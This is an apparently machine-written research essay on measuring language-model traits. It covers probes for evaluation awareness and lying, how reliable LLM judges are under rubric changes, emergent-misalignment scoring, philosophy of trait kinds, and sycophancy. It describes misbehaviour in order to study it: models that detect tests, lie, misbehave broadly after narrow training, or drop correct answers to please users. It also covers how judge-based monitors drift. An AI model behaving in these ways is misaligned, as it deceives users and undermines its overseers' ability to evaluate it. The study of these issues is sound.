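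Some evidence suggests that a probe relies less on format when its training examples cover all four combinations of purpose (test or real use) and format (benchmark or casual). In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) first trained a probe on benchmark questions and casual user requests. It classified 94.5% of user requests as tests after a language model had rewritten them in benchmark format. This error fell to 7.2% with a second probe trained on all four combinations. The second probe may have improved partly by learning to recognize the single dialogue dataset that supplied all the casual test prompts.

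In a harder test, Von Klinski and colleagues trained a truth probe on simple facts and added questions with a system-prompt instruction to answer incorrectly, so that truth and obedience conflict. On their test with sums in brackets, the new probe scored 1.000, compared with 0.105 for a similar probe trained without these questions. This is unsurprising because they designed the training data to separate truth from obedience. More impressively, the new probe's AUROC on true and false answers from characters such as the flat-earther was 0.976, compared with 0.885 for the similar probe.

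A crossed design can separate only the meanings its author thought of. Von Klinski and colleagues tested for three: obedience, how likely the model was to give the answer, and what the character believes. In Gemma 4 31B, an older probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" passed all three tests almost perfectly, but it scored 0.171 on the characters' answers. The researchers suspect another correlate that they haven't identified.

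## Do judge models follow the definition in the rubric?

Crossed training examples only help if they are sorted correctly. In most trait pipelines a judge model sorts them, so the result depends on whether the judge applies the definition in its rubric. The judge may instead change its score when only the wording of the rubric changes, or keep the same score when the rubric's meaning changes.

A judge can pass either test alone without following the rubric. One that ignored the rubric would give the same score under every paraphrase, and one that answered at random would often change its verdict when the meaning changed. Researchers therefore need both tests, and they also need to know how often the judge changes its verdict when given the same prompt twice.

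### Turning a criterion into its opposite

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested the second failure by reversing criteria from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, where doctors write the criteria for each case. They sampled 1,000 conversations with replies from two models, Gemma-7b and Llama-3.1-8B. Mistral-7B rewrote one criterion per conversation to mean the opposite, and the researchers inspected the results by hand. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then judged whether each reply met the original criterion and whether it met the reversed one.

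The verdict flipped, as it should, in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma's replies and 32.2% with Llama's. These figures make it sound as if the judge hardly read the criteria, but the breakdown is less damning:

| Verdicts on a criterion and its reverse | Gemma's replies | Llama's replies |
|---|---|---|
| One met, the other not | 168 | 322 |
| Neither met | 824 | 646 |
| Both met | 8 | 31 |

"Neither met" can be correct. If a criterion requires the right starting dose of a drug and its reverse requires a wrong one, a reply that mentions no dose fails both. "Both met" is much harder to defend, and it was rare. The judge may have marked almost everything "not met", which would produce the same table, so we can't tell from this test how often it ignored the reversal.

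A companion test gave a more worrying result. Mistral-7B wrote one reply meant to satisfy a criterion and another meant to violate it, and the same judge graded both. The judge graded 37.7% of the 493 pairs correctly, got 17.8% backwards, and gave both replies the same verdict in the rest. Some of Mistral's replies may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended, but the judge seems to have trouble reading answers, which would make it unreliable under any rubric.

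The judge is also a small model from 2024, much less capable than the judges available in late 2026. Bagaria and colleagues sampled its outputs at a setting that makes them vary from run to run and did not regrade identical prompts, so some of the flips may be due to chance. The result is a good reason to check a small judge before using it, but it is weak evidence about current judges.

### Strict and lenient policies

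Newer judges do respond to changes of meaning. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) ran both kinds of test on judges that read a written policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, and label the actions safe or unsafe. The four main judges were GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2.

To change the meaning, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks, for instance by changing "any violation" to "clear and significant violations". This flipped 32% to 71% of the verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe, whereas chance would have produced flips in both directions. Nobody knows exactly how many verdicts should have flipped, but people's strict and lenient labels differed on half of the 300 cases in the main sample from that benchmark, so changes of this size are plausible.

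To change only the phrasing, they reordered clauses, swapped in synonyms or moved the exceptions to the front. Three annotators certified that each rewrite meant the same as the original. The researchers then calculated

excess flips = flips after rewording − flips on an identical prompt

and found up to 9.1 percentage points. Moving the exceptions did the most damage in three of the four judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model that they tested separately, had no excess flips.

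Weng and colleagues conclude that the judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes with "comparable strength". That seems too harsh, because the smallest effect of a change in meaning was more than three times the largest effect of a change in phrasing.

They also report that 18% to 43% of flips were on clear-cut cases after equivalent rewrites, including 31% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are shares of the flips, which may themselves be few. Three of the five kinds of rewrite were certified as equivalent, so if flips fell evenly across all five kinds, and across equal numbers of clear and ambiguous cases, 3/5 × 1/2 = 30% would be in this category by chance. The 31% for GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore compatible with ordinary noise.

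### Renumbering the scale

Many trait judges give a number instead of a verdict, and the number should only stand for the description attached to it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this by reversing the scale while keeping the descriptions, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". They then converted the new scores back with

converted score = 6 − reversed score

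A judge that follows the descriptions gives an excellent answer 5 on the normal scale and 1 on the reversed scale, which converts back to 5. A judge biased toward the number 4 gives it 4 on both scales, and the 4 on the reversed scale converts to 2.

The researchers also ran the normal scale twice, to see how often each judge agreed with itself. The results for two judges rating summaries show why this matters:

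| Judge | Same scale twice | Normal and reversed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.04 |

Reversing the scale reduced GPT-5.4's consistency only slightly and Gemma's by more, although the two judges look about equally good in the middle column. On the original scale, Gemma repeated its scores almost perfectly, while GPT-5.4 was less consistent.

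Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the loss was positive in 34 of 35 combinations and above 0.02 in 30. The largest loss was 0.333, for Gemma on a ten-point scale, where exact matches are harder than on a shorter scale. A move from 4 to 3 counts as much as a move from 5 to 1, so these figures are a better measure of how often the numbering mattered than of how much.

The result matters for trait judges because their scales don't all run in the same direction. The usual trait-vector rubric gives 0 to an answer without the trait and 100 to one that shows it strongly. A judge prompt in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives 0 to a completely misaligned answer and 100 to a perfectly aligned one. Even if the definitions matched, 20 on one scale might not mean the same as 80 on the other.

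Kim and colleagues suggest scoring in both directions and averaging. This brought scores closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations, although correlations rose by at most 0.04. Some of that gain could come from averaging two noisy scores. They also found that six of the seven judges lost most on coherence or relevance and least on factual consistency, which a judge can check against the source text. A judge usually has no source text to check malice against, so trait scores may be among the more fragile.

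### Paraphrasing the instruction

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured the effect of paraphrase on 25 judges. They gave each judge the same item under two wordings, such as asking whether a statement is "factually correct" or "accurate", and repeated the prompts to measure ordinary noise. The figures below are the agreement lost to rewording, beyond what was lost to repetition:

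| Task | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 0.181 |
| Decide whether a statement is true | 0.057 |
| Pick the better response | 0.045 |
| Pick the more relevant passage | 0.034 |

The averages leave out judges that agreed with themselves less than 90% of the time on a task, because their agreement had little room to fall. When the researchers accounted for the similarity of models from the same company, only the first two losses were reliably above 0.02, the smallest effect they had decided to treat as meaningful.

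The coherence task is the closest to trait scoring because it asks for a rating of a fairly vague quality. Claude Haiku gave the same coherence rating 99.8% of the time when the wording stayed the same, but only 79.2% when the wording changed. A five-point scale leaves more room for small disagreements than a yes-or-no question, but coherence still had the largest drop in consistency with its ratings collapsed to two categories.

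These paraphrases were short instructions, not full rubrics, and no independent person checked that each pair called for the same judgment. A detailed definition could make a judge model more consistent by settling borderline cases, or less consistent by adding more wording that can affect its judgments.

Tests suggest that longer, more detailed rubrics don't remove the problem. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics from six methods, using DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. Even for the best method, scores under the original and paraphrased rubrics had an average rank correlation of only 0.70, though part of that disagreement will be noise in the judge's scoring. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reworded and reordered rubrics for GPT-4o-mini and found that scores shifted more with methods that use the rubric as written than with one that first converts it into a fixed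 scoring specification.

Even the order of the definitions can change a model's labels. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters classify political events using a codebook, the list of categories and definitions that social scientists give to human coders. Reversing the order of the entries while keeping every definition the same changed 21.2% of the labels on a set of 312 examples.

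*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a fully paraphrased judge prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own reliability test. Such a test may be excessive for a strong judge like GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is a sensible default for an untested judge.

### When an edit changes both wording and meaning

People usually edit a rubric to improve its content, so the wording and the meaning change together. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations for Japan, with a language model drafting changes and doctors reviewing them. In 44 cases the conversation stayed the same, so the researchers could have Qwen3.8-27B grade the same replies under both a plain translation of the criteria and the adapted version.

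| Change to the criterion | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None | 7.3% |
| New translation by the language model | 10.7% |
| Any change to the text | 17.7% |
| Adaptation to Japanese healthcare | 25.5% |

About 7% of verdicts change with no edit, as the first row shows. A new translation added only about 3 percentage points, while adaptations that deliberately changed the content added about 18. The 17.7% is therefore not a measure of sensitivity to phrasing.

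Many of those changes were improvements. One translated criterion, from a Brazilian case about chest pain, required the reply to give Brazilian emergency numbers. None of the 54 replies met it, but 48 did when the criterion asked for the Japanese number instead, so the judge was right to change its verdicts. This is encouraging evidence that a current judge of moderate size can follow a specific criterion, although "gives the right phone number" is much easier to check than "shows malice".

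The average score rose by only 0.027 and the ranking of the 18 models changed little, so someone comparing leaderboards could have missed that many criteria now measured something different.

### The name and the definition

A trait rubric usually contains a name, such as "evil", and a definition. If the two conflict, the judge may go by what it already associates with the name. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this on political texts by attaching each definition to a different category's name. A model that followed the definitions would have labeled each text with the name now attached to the definition it fit.

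Mistral-7B mostly didn't:

| Texts | Followed the definition | Kept the original name |
|---|---|---|
| Protests in the United States | 11% | 56% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 13% | 21% |
| Party manifestos | 3% | 30% |

The remaining answers matched neither or were invalid. Llama 3.3 70B did somewhat better on the first two sets, following the definition 24.5% of the time, but never followed it on the manifestos. It kept the original name 45% to 57% of the time. Further training on human-labeled examples made two smaller models more accurate under the normal codebook, but mainly made them more likely to keep the original names.

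This is an extreme test. If a codebook defined a march and called it a "strike", a careful human coder might assume it was a typo. The models are also all fairly old. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) had already proposed the same kind of swap to check for over-reliance on names. He and colleagues tried it too, and performance was low. But their prompts still contained some of the old names, so they don't attribute the result to the names' familiar meanings.

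Hiding the category names is a less demanding test. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) hid them in codebooks for political texts and found little evidence that the names caused the main confusion among categories about politicians claiming credit. So a judge can sometimes rely on the definition when nothing contradicts it.

A conflict between a trait's name and its definition is less obvious than a swapped label. Izawa and colleagues' definition of evil doesn't cover the indifferent official, but a judge that relies on the word "evil" may still score him highly, and adding indifference to the definition would hardly change his score. Such a judge would also flag any false statement as hallucination, whatever motive the definition requires. Researchers could check for this by replacing the trait's name with "Trait A" throughout the rubric and scoring the same answers again.

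Worked examples in the prompt can make a model use new names for definitions. When Mishra and colleagues gave every definition a different name but left the old labels on similar example texts, Mistral's F1 (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) for the new names was about 0.02. Relabeling the examples to match the definitions raised it to between 0.49 and 0.70. But the model may have been copying labels from similar texts instead of applying the definitions. Under the normal codebook, choosing the most common label among the examples achieved 74% to 93% of the benefit that examples gave Mistral on two of the three sets.

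### Why agreement between judges is not validity

When judges disagree, an obvious response is to clarify the rubric. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the clauses on which five current judges disagreed most. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

On a benchmark of news summaries, clarification raised agreement among the judges, measured by alpha, by 0.069, to about 0.65. Their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. Rank correlation with the experts changed by an estimated −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021), so a large improvement is unlikely. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved by the study's criteria.

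One plausible explanation is that an unclear clause has several reasonable readings, and the editor has to choose one. The judges then converge on the editor's reading, which may differ from the human experts' reading. Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the five judges, and two others were Claude models, so its wording may have been particularly clear to this panel.

If five judges all treat swearing as a sign of evil, they will all give too high an evil score to a kind person who swears while fixing someone's computer. Their agreement shows that the scores are reliable across judges, but the scores could be measuring rudeness instead of evil.

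Shared mistakes of this sort seem common. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language-model judges with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities over permitted answers. On all seven sets of graded ratings, the judges agreed more with one another than with human labels. On the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have done so about 50% of the time.

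The human labels are also imperfect. Raters often disagreed, and they followed each benchmark's original instructions, while the judges read the researchers' own version of the rubric. Some of the "errors" the judges shared may be reasonable readings of different instructions. But for the same reason, agreement among the judges can't show whether they measured what the human raters did.

Roy and colleagues found that validity can improve while agreement between judges stays nearly the same. They had a model produce answers written to score highly on a criterion while violating its purpose. Revising the criteria lowered the success rate of these answers from 46.4% to 36.0%, while the judges' agreement (alpha) moved only from 0.531 to 0.519.

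### Replacing the judge model

Companies update their models often, so a long-running study may have to change its judge even if the rubric stays the same. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, scored a fixed set of machine-learning research proposals with old and new versions of three open models:

| New judge | Change in average score | Change in the top 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, replacing 3.5 | 0.33 standard deviations more lenient | 37% |
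| Gemma 4, replacing 3 | 0.11 stricter, but possibly no change | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.2, replacing 3.1 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

The average is misleading for Mistral, because the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, so someone reading a few of its reviews might not have noticed how little the scores varied. Paraphrasing the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, though the same paraphrase had made no difference to the old version. A rubric that works well with one version of a judge model can therefore fail with the next version.

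A shift as small as Qwen's would matter for monitoring a rare trait. If "evil" scores follow a normal distribution, a monitor that flags answers more than two standard deviations above the old average flags 2.3% of them. If a new judge raises every score by 0.3 standard deviations, the monitor flags 4.5%, and the monitored model appears to give evil answers almost twice as often. Regrading a fixed set of old answers would reveal the shift, and subtracting 0.3 standard deviations from each new score would correct it. This kind of correction doesn't work for the new Mistral, because its scores no longer show most of the differences between answers.

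Trait vectors may be less sensitive to the choice of judge than trait scores are, since Moskvoretskii and colleagues' vectors barely changed direction when they changed the judge. This is plausible because the judge only decides which answers to keep, and changing a few of those decisions has little effect on an average over many answers.

### Several ways to score misalignment

Researchers have published several substantially different rubrics for "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave more widely. Scores from these rubrics often go by the same name.

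*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* uses a single scale for whether an answer is harmful, dangerous or unethical, and counts coherent answers that score below 30 out of 100 as misaligned. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) rates severity from 1 to 5 and counts answers that score 4 or 5. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) has the judge choose from categories such as harmful activities, risky activities and AI supremacy, and say whether the problem is overt, concealed or subtle. Openly reckless investment advice could count as misaligned under the *It's Just a Small Weapon* rubric but score below 4 under the *BLOCK-EM* one.

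How refusals are counted can matter just as much. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) includes refusals in the total for some behaviors and excludes them for others. If a model gives 100 coherent answers, of which 50 are refusals and 20 are misaligned, the misalignment rate is 20% with refusals included and 40% with them excluded. Both methods are defensible, but readers need to know which one was used.

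A good judge can apply at least one such rubric much as people do. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 85.1% of the answers that people called misaligned and cleared 98.9% of the rest. If 10% of answers were misaligned, it would flag about 9.5% of all answers, close to the true rate even though it misses about one misaligned answer in seven. This is fairly strong evidence for that judge with that rubric, but it doesn't show how rewording the rubric would change the results, or whether a judge of sycophancy would do as well.

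### One description in every role

In the usual trait-vector recipe, the prompts, questions and rubric can all come from one short description of the trait, and the same judge both filters the answers and scores the steered text. An early misunderstanding of the trait can therefore go undetected in every later check.

Suppose that a judge mistakes rudeness for evil, and the "evil" prompts produce 100 answers:

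| Answers | Number | Judge's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Rude and malicious | 50 | Keep |
| Polite and malicious | 30 | Discard |
| Rude and harmless | 20 | Keep |

Before filtering, 80% of the answers are malicious and 70% are rude. Of the 70 answers that remain, 71% are malicious and all are rude. If the contrasting answers are neither malicious nor rude, filtering changes the vector from mostly representing malice to mostly representing rudeness. Steering with it makes a model ruder, and the same judge scores the model's answers as more evil, so the researchers conclude that the vector works.

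The test is only partly circular, because the model being studied still has to write the answers and could fail to produce anything that the judge scores as evil. A high score after steering shows that the vector affects something the judge responds to, and held-out questions show that the effect extends beyond the original questions. But if the held-out questions came from the same description, they won't test for kinds of evil that the description left out.

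Adding a second judge removes the first judge's quirks, but the second judge uses the same rubric and, if Rao and Callison-Burch's results carry over to traits, will often make the same mistakes. It would be more informative to have people label a sample of the answers, including the discarded ones, using a definition they wrote without seeing the original. In the example above, they would find 30 malicious answers that the judge had discarded.

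## What would make a trait word name something real in a model?

Independent human labels can show whether a judge applies a trait's definition correctly, but not whether the behaviors in the definition belong together. Suppose a researcher calls a model "frondish" if it praises users' poems, rounds numbers up and overuses semicolons. Judges could apply this rubric with near-perfect agreement, and the usual method could produce a "frondish" vector that steers a model towards all three habits. Nothing in this procedure would reveal that the grouping is arbitrary.

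Philosophers often discuss this problem in terms of carving nature at its joints. The image comes from Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates compares good classification to a butcher cutting at the joints instead of hacking through the bone. Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, argues that if we want to use a category to predict or explain things, its boundaries have to fit the causes at work in the world. The definition of "gene" therefore depends on biology, while people can define "fish fork" more or less as they like.

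Boyd also allows for mixtures. Being legally married in New York State, for example, depends partly on facts about consent and partly on legal convention. Trait words for models may be mixed in the same way. People decide which answers count as harmful, but whether a model that gives one kind of harmful answer also tends to give another kind is a fact about the model.

### Three views of what a trait word must do

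Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Concept of Validity* (2004) that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results. A thermometer meets this condition because heat makes the liquid expand. A calendar doesn't, even though it predicts the temperature fairly well, because changes in temperature don't change the date.

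On this causal view, an "evil" vector that consists mostly of rudeness is not a valid measure of malice, because malice doesn't produce its scores, even if they track malice closely on the training examples. A high correlation therefore can't establish validity by itself.

Boyd's own account, the cluster view, is less strict about definitions. Tigers typically have stripes, a certain build and certain habits, but an animal can lack some of these and still be a tiger. "Tiger" is a real category because mechanisms such as interbreeding keep these properties together. Boyd calls such a category a homeostatic property cluster, a set of properties that often occur together because of one or more mechanisms. He also expects borderline cases. When one species is splitting into two, some populations don't clearly belong to either, and a sharper definition would hide how evolution works.

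The cluster view suits character traits, since few people think every evil answer has the same features. It also gives researchers a reason to revise a definition. If the same mechanism in a model produced both malice and indifference to suffering, the indifferent official would probably count as "evil", even if the original definition left him out.

Boyd was answering the philosopher Ian Hacking, who had objected that people change in response to how others classify them, so the boundaries between kinds of people depend partly on the classification. Boyd replied that this is ordinary causal influence, and that a category can support predictions even if people helped create it. I think this reply works, but the objection still matters in practice for language models. A company that trains a model to avoid the behaviors its rubric lists as sycophancy may separate behaviors that used to go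 together, so the word may fit one version of the model but not the next.

A trait word isn't necessarily arbitrary just because it doesn't name a property cluster. In *NK≠HPC*, Magnus (2014) argues that some natural kinds consist of property clusters, but that this isn't what makes something a natural kind in general.

The prediction view requires much less. *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality* (Buss and Craik, 1983) treats a trait word as a summary of what someone has done. "Mary is arrogant" means that, over some period, she performed arrogant acts more often than is normal. We can predict from this that she will continue, but it doesn't explain any of the acts. Similarly, calling a glass brittle doesn't explain why it shattered, whereas its molecular structure does. On this view, saying that a model threatened a user because it is evil doesn't explain the threat.

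The best argument for the prediction view is that researchers can establish and use a regularity before they know its cause. Hogan Assessments, which sells personality tests, goes further and argues that a test should just predict outcomes, because nobody has found anatomical or neurological structures that correspond to traits. The company has an obvious interest in this standard, and its argument is also weaker for language models, because researchers can inspect and change their activations.

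Buss and Craik also studied which acts people associate with a trait word. For "dominant", 79 judges rated how well each of 100 acts exemplified the trait. Forbidding someone to leave the room was among the clearest examples, and walking ahead of everybody else was among the weakest. The judges' average ratings were very reliable (0.95), but the average agreement between two judges was only 0.20.

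If every pair agreed to the same extent, one judge's ratings would correlate only about 0.44 with the average of the other 78. All the acts came from a list of dominant behavior, so agreement would have been higher if some obvious non-examples had been included. But a single researcher or language model often writes the definition of a model's trait, and these figures suggest that one writer's idea of a trait can be a poor guide to what people generally mean by the word.

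### Are people consistent?

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether human traits meet even the weakest of these standards. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave schoolchildren chances to be dishonest in various situations. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Social–Cognitive Approach*, knowing whether a child cheated on a test was almost no help in predicting whether the child would steal money.

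Walter Mischel extended the doubt to traits in general in *Personality and Assessment* (1968), a review of existing research. He found that correlations between a person's behavior in different situations rarely exceeded 0.30 to 0.40. A correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9% of the variance. About four decades later, Mischel wrote that researchers had been "looking in the wrong places" for the coherence of personality. He also objected that some psychologists had misread him as denying that personality exists.

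Philosophers later used similar evidence to argue against the idea that most people have virtues such as compassion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) describes an experiment in which participants heard a crash and a woman's scream from the next room. Of the participants who were alone, 70% helped, compared with 7% of those who were with a stranger who didn't react.

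This is a large effect of the situation, but people could still have stable differences in helpfulness. The most helpful people could be the same in both situations, even if far fewer help when a stranger is present. In the same way, a system prompt might make every model more sycophantic without changing which model is the most sycophantic.

The main reply to Mischel was that single acts are noisy and that researchers should average over many of them. Suppose that any two acts correlate at r. The correlation between the average of k acts and the average of k others is then

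kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

and the correlation between the average of k acts and one new act is

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.2, these formulas give:

| Acts averaged | Correlation with another average | Correlation with one new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 25 | 0.86 | 0.42 |

The last column never rises above √0.2, or about 0.45, however many acts we observe. This is roughly the compromise that *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* proposes. Mischel's side was right that traits are weak predictors of what someone will do at a particular moment, and his critics were right that traits predict long-run tendencies well.

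The meaning of the averages depends on which acts go into them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes stability (behaving similarly when the same kind of situation recurs) from consistency (behaving similarly across different situations). Someone may always eat moderately in restaurants but drink too much at parties. Averaging over a hundred of their restaurant meals would give a very stable score, but calling it "temperance" would be misleading. The philosophers who doubt that most people have general virtues accept narrower, "local" traits, such as moderation in restaurants.

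Averaging many answers can also produce a stable score from weakly related questions. If the answers to a benchmark's 1,000 questions had an average pairwise correlation of only 0.01 across models, the formula would still give a correlation of 0.91 between the benchmark's scores and those from another 1,000 questions of the same kind. A stable benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that the questions measure a single trait.

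### Where the trait words came from

Psychologists found many of their trait words in the dictionary. According to the lexical hypothesis, people develop words for the differences between people that matter most in their lives, so ordinary language is a good place to look for traits. Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert counted 17,953 English words that could describe differences in personality. Later researchers asked people to rate themselves or others on such words and looked for groups of words whose ratings rose and fell together. This work led to the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

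The lexical hypothesis is plausible for people, but it gives only limited support for using the same words for language models. Trait words became common because they helped people describe one another, and researchers grouped them using ratings of people. English speakers had little reason to develop a word for claiming to have run code they never ran. A model also learns from text which trait words usually go together, so it could describe itself as both talkative and outgoing even if those behaviors don't go together in its answers.

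Two mistakes are easy to make with inherited words. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two measures capture the same thing because they share a name, as when people treat the various "hallucination" scores as comparable. The jangle fallacy is assuming that two measures capture different things because their names differ. For example, some tests of "emotional intelligence" measure only ordinary personality traits or IQ.

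### Four tests for a language model

The three views suggest four tests. Suppose the definition of "sycophancy" covers both praising bad work and abandoning a correct answer when the user objects.

| Test | Question | View it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Covariation | Do the behaviors vary together across situations and models? | Prediction |
| Shared cause | Does the same part of the model's computation help produce them? | Cluster |
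| Intervention | Does changing that cause move all the behaviors and little else? | Causal |
| Training | Does training one behavior change the others? | Cluster |

Passing the covariation test is enough for the prediction view. The cluster view also requires it, because there has to be a cluster to explain. Researchers should run the test both across models and within one. If some companies train their models more heavily on users' approval, those models may praise bad work more often and also give in more often. The two behaviors would then correlate across models, even if any given model tends to do them in different situations. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden make the same point about people in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*. A cause of differences between individuals may not explain what happens within any one of them, so researchers have to study individuals separately.

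To test for a shared cause, researchers trace each behavior to the activations or components that contribute to it. The cluster view allows several overlapping mechanisms, whereas the causal view requires an attribute whose variation produces the score. A shared cause may also be too general to support a particular trait word. For example, Izawa and colleagues' "Style Modulation Heads" contributed to both evil and humor, but this does little to show that they are one trait.

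The intervention test addresses this problem by requiring that little else changes. It is closest to the causal view because it checks whether changing the supposed attribute changes the behavior. But a trait vector can pass too easily if the definition names every behavior in the test. Suppose praising bad work depends on one direction, (1, 0), and giving in depends on a separate one, (0, 1). Prompts that ask for both behaviors give the vector (1, 1), and steering with it increases both. The "frondish" vector could pass in the same way.

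A more informative test is to build a vector from examples of one behavior and see whether it changes the other. In this example, a vector built from praise alone would be (1, 0), which leaves giving in unchanged. If a vector built from praise did increase giving in, that would be much better evidence of a common cause, provided it didn't also change unrelated behavior, such as how often the model refuses requests or makes arithmetic mistakes.

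The training test checks whether training a model to change one of a trait's behaviors also changes the others. This is close to what Boyd means by homeostasis, and it matters in practice because a developer can't train on every form of a trait. Emergent misalignment is a known case of one trained behavior spreading to others. But spread alone doesn't show that the trait word names something real, because the change may be too broad. If training against undeserved praise makes a model refuse almost everything, the model will also give in to users less often. Researchers would need control behaviors to notice the broader change.

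The tests can disagree because they concern different facts about a model:

- **Separate mechanisms, same training.** Training on users' approval strengthens praise and giving in through different mechanisms. The word passes the covariation test across models but fails the shared-cause test.
- **A shared cause that rarely varies.** Steering along one direction changes both behaviors, but the direction hardly varies in ordinary conversations, where other influences matter more. The word passes the intervention test but fails the covariation test within that model.
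- **A narrow fix.** The behaviors share a cause, but training teaches the model a separate rule against praising bad essays. The word passes the intervention test but fails this run of the training test.

How much it matters that a trait word fails a test depends on what the word is used for. Someone choosing between finished models can rely on a word that passes only the covariation test, as long as the new models resemble those in the test. Someone who tracks praise during training as a sign that the model is giving in needs more than covariation, because in the first case above a developer could remove the praise and the model would still give in as much as before.

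## Is sycophancy one trait or several?

Sycophancy looks like several partly overlapping behaviors, but the evidence that models produce them through separate mechanisms is weaker than it first appears. Researchers have studied sycophancy in more ways than most traits, from surveys of experts to steering experiments, so there is some evidence on each of the four tests: covariation, shared cause, intervention and training.

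### What researchers call sycophancy

In dictionaries, a sycophant flatters powerful people insincerely in order to gain something. AI researchers have mostly dropped the motive, and many of them have dropped the flattery as well. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, sorted 70 papers by whether the model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or subtly. A paper can count in more than one cell:

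| What the model responds to | Openly | Subtly |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that someone can check | 44 | 11 |
| Opinions and values | 30 | 16 |
| The user's abilities or character | 12 | 1 |
| The user's feelings | 11 | 5 |

The most common subject by far is a model that goes along with a factual error. Open flattery, the core of the dictionary meaning of sycophancy, appears in only 12 of the papers.

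Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, 47 of whom had written papers in the review. Of these experts, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. They agreed much less about what it is. Each expert rated 24 behaviors from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic), and the researchers summarized the agreement with an intraclass correlation, or ICC:

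ICC = variance between behaviors / total variance of single ratings

The ICC for single experts was 0.184, which means that differences between the behaviors explain about 18% of the variance in the ratings. The rest comes from some experts rating everything higher or lower than others, disagreements about particular behaviors, and noise.

The ICC for the average of all 106 experts was 0.960, which is the same finding in another form. Averaging over many raters cancels out much of their disagreement, just as averaging over many acts does, and the same formula with r = 0.184 and k = 106 gives 0.960. Another panel of 106 experts would therefore put the behaviors in nearly the same order, though any two experts may still define the trait differently.

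Ye and colleagues take the gap between the two figures as evidence that the construct is fragmented. The low figure does support this, but two things weaken it as evidence. Buss and Craik's judges agreed about as little (0.20) on which acts were good examples of dominance, so low agreement may be normal for trait words. Ye and colleagues also reversed the ratings of nine behaviors that are the opposite of sycophantic, apparently before they computed the ICC. Suppose every expert gives +2 to abandoning a correct answer and −2 to correcting a user's mistake. The experts agree perfectly that the two behaviors are very different, but after the reversal both score +2, so the ICC can't detect the difference.

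Experts gave the highest rating to a model that changes a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user objects. They rated deference to the user's position about the same whether it was open (1.13 on average) or subtle (1.20). Behavior directed at the person averaged 1.15 for open forms but 0.14, close to neutral, for subtle ones such as a deferential tone. There were only 24 behaviors, so choosing a few different ones could have changed these averages, but experts seem to disagree most about where warmth and tact become sycophancy.

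### Is Gemini the most sycophantic model or the least?

Results from two well-known benchmarks seem to support opposite answers. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked models questions about mathematics and medicine, then objected to their answers with increasingly forceful rebuttals. Gemini changed its answer most often (62.47%) and ChatGPT least often (56.71%). Claude's rate was 57.44%, according to a summary by the United Nations University.

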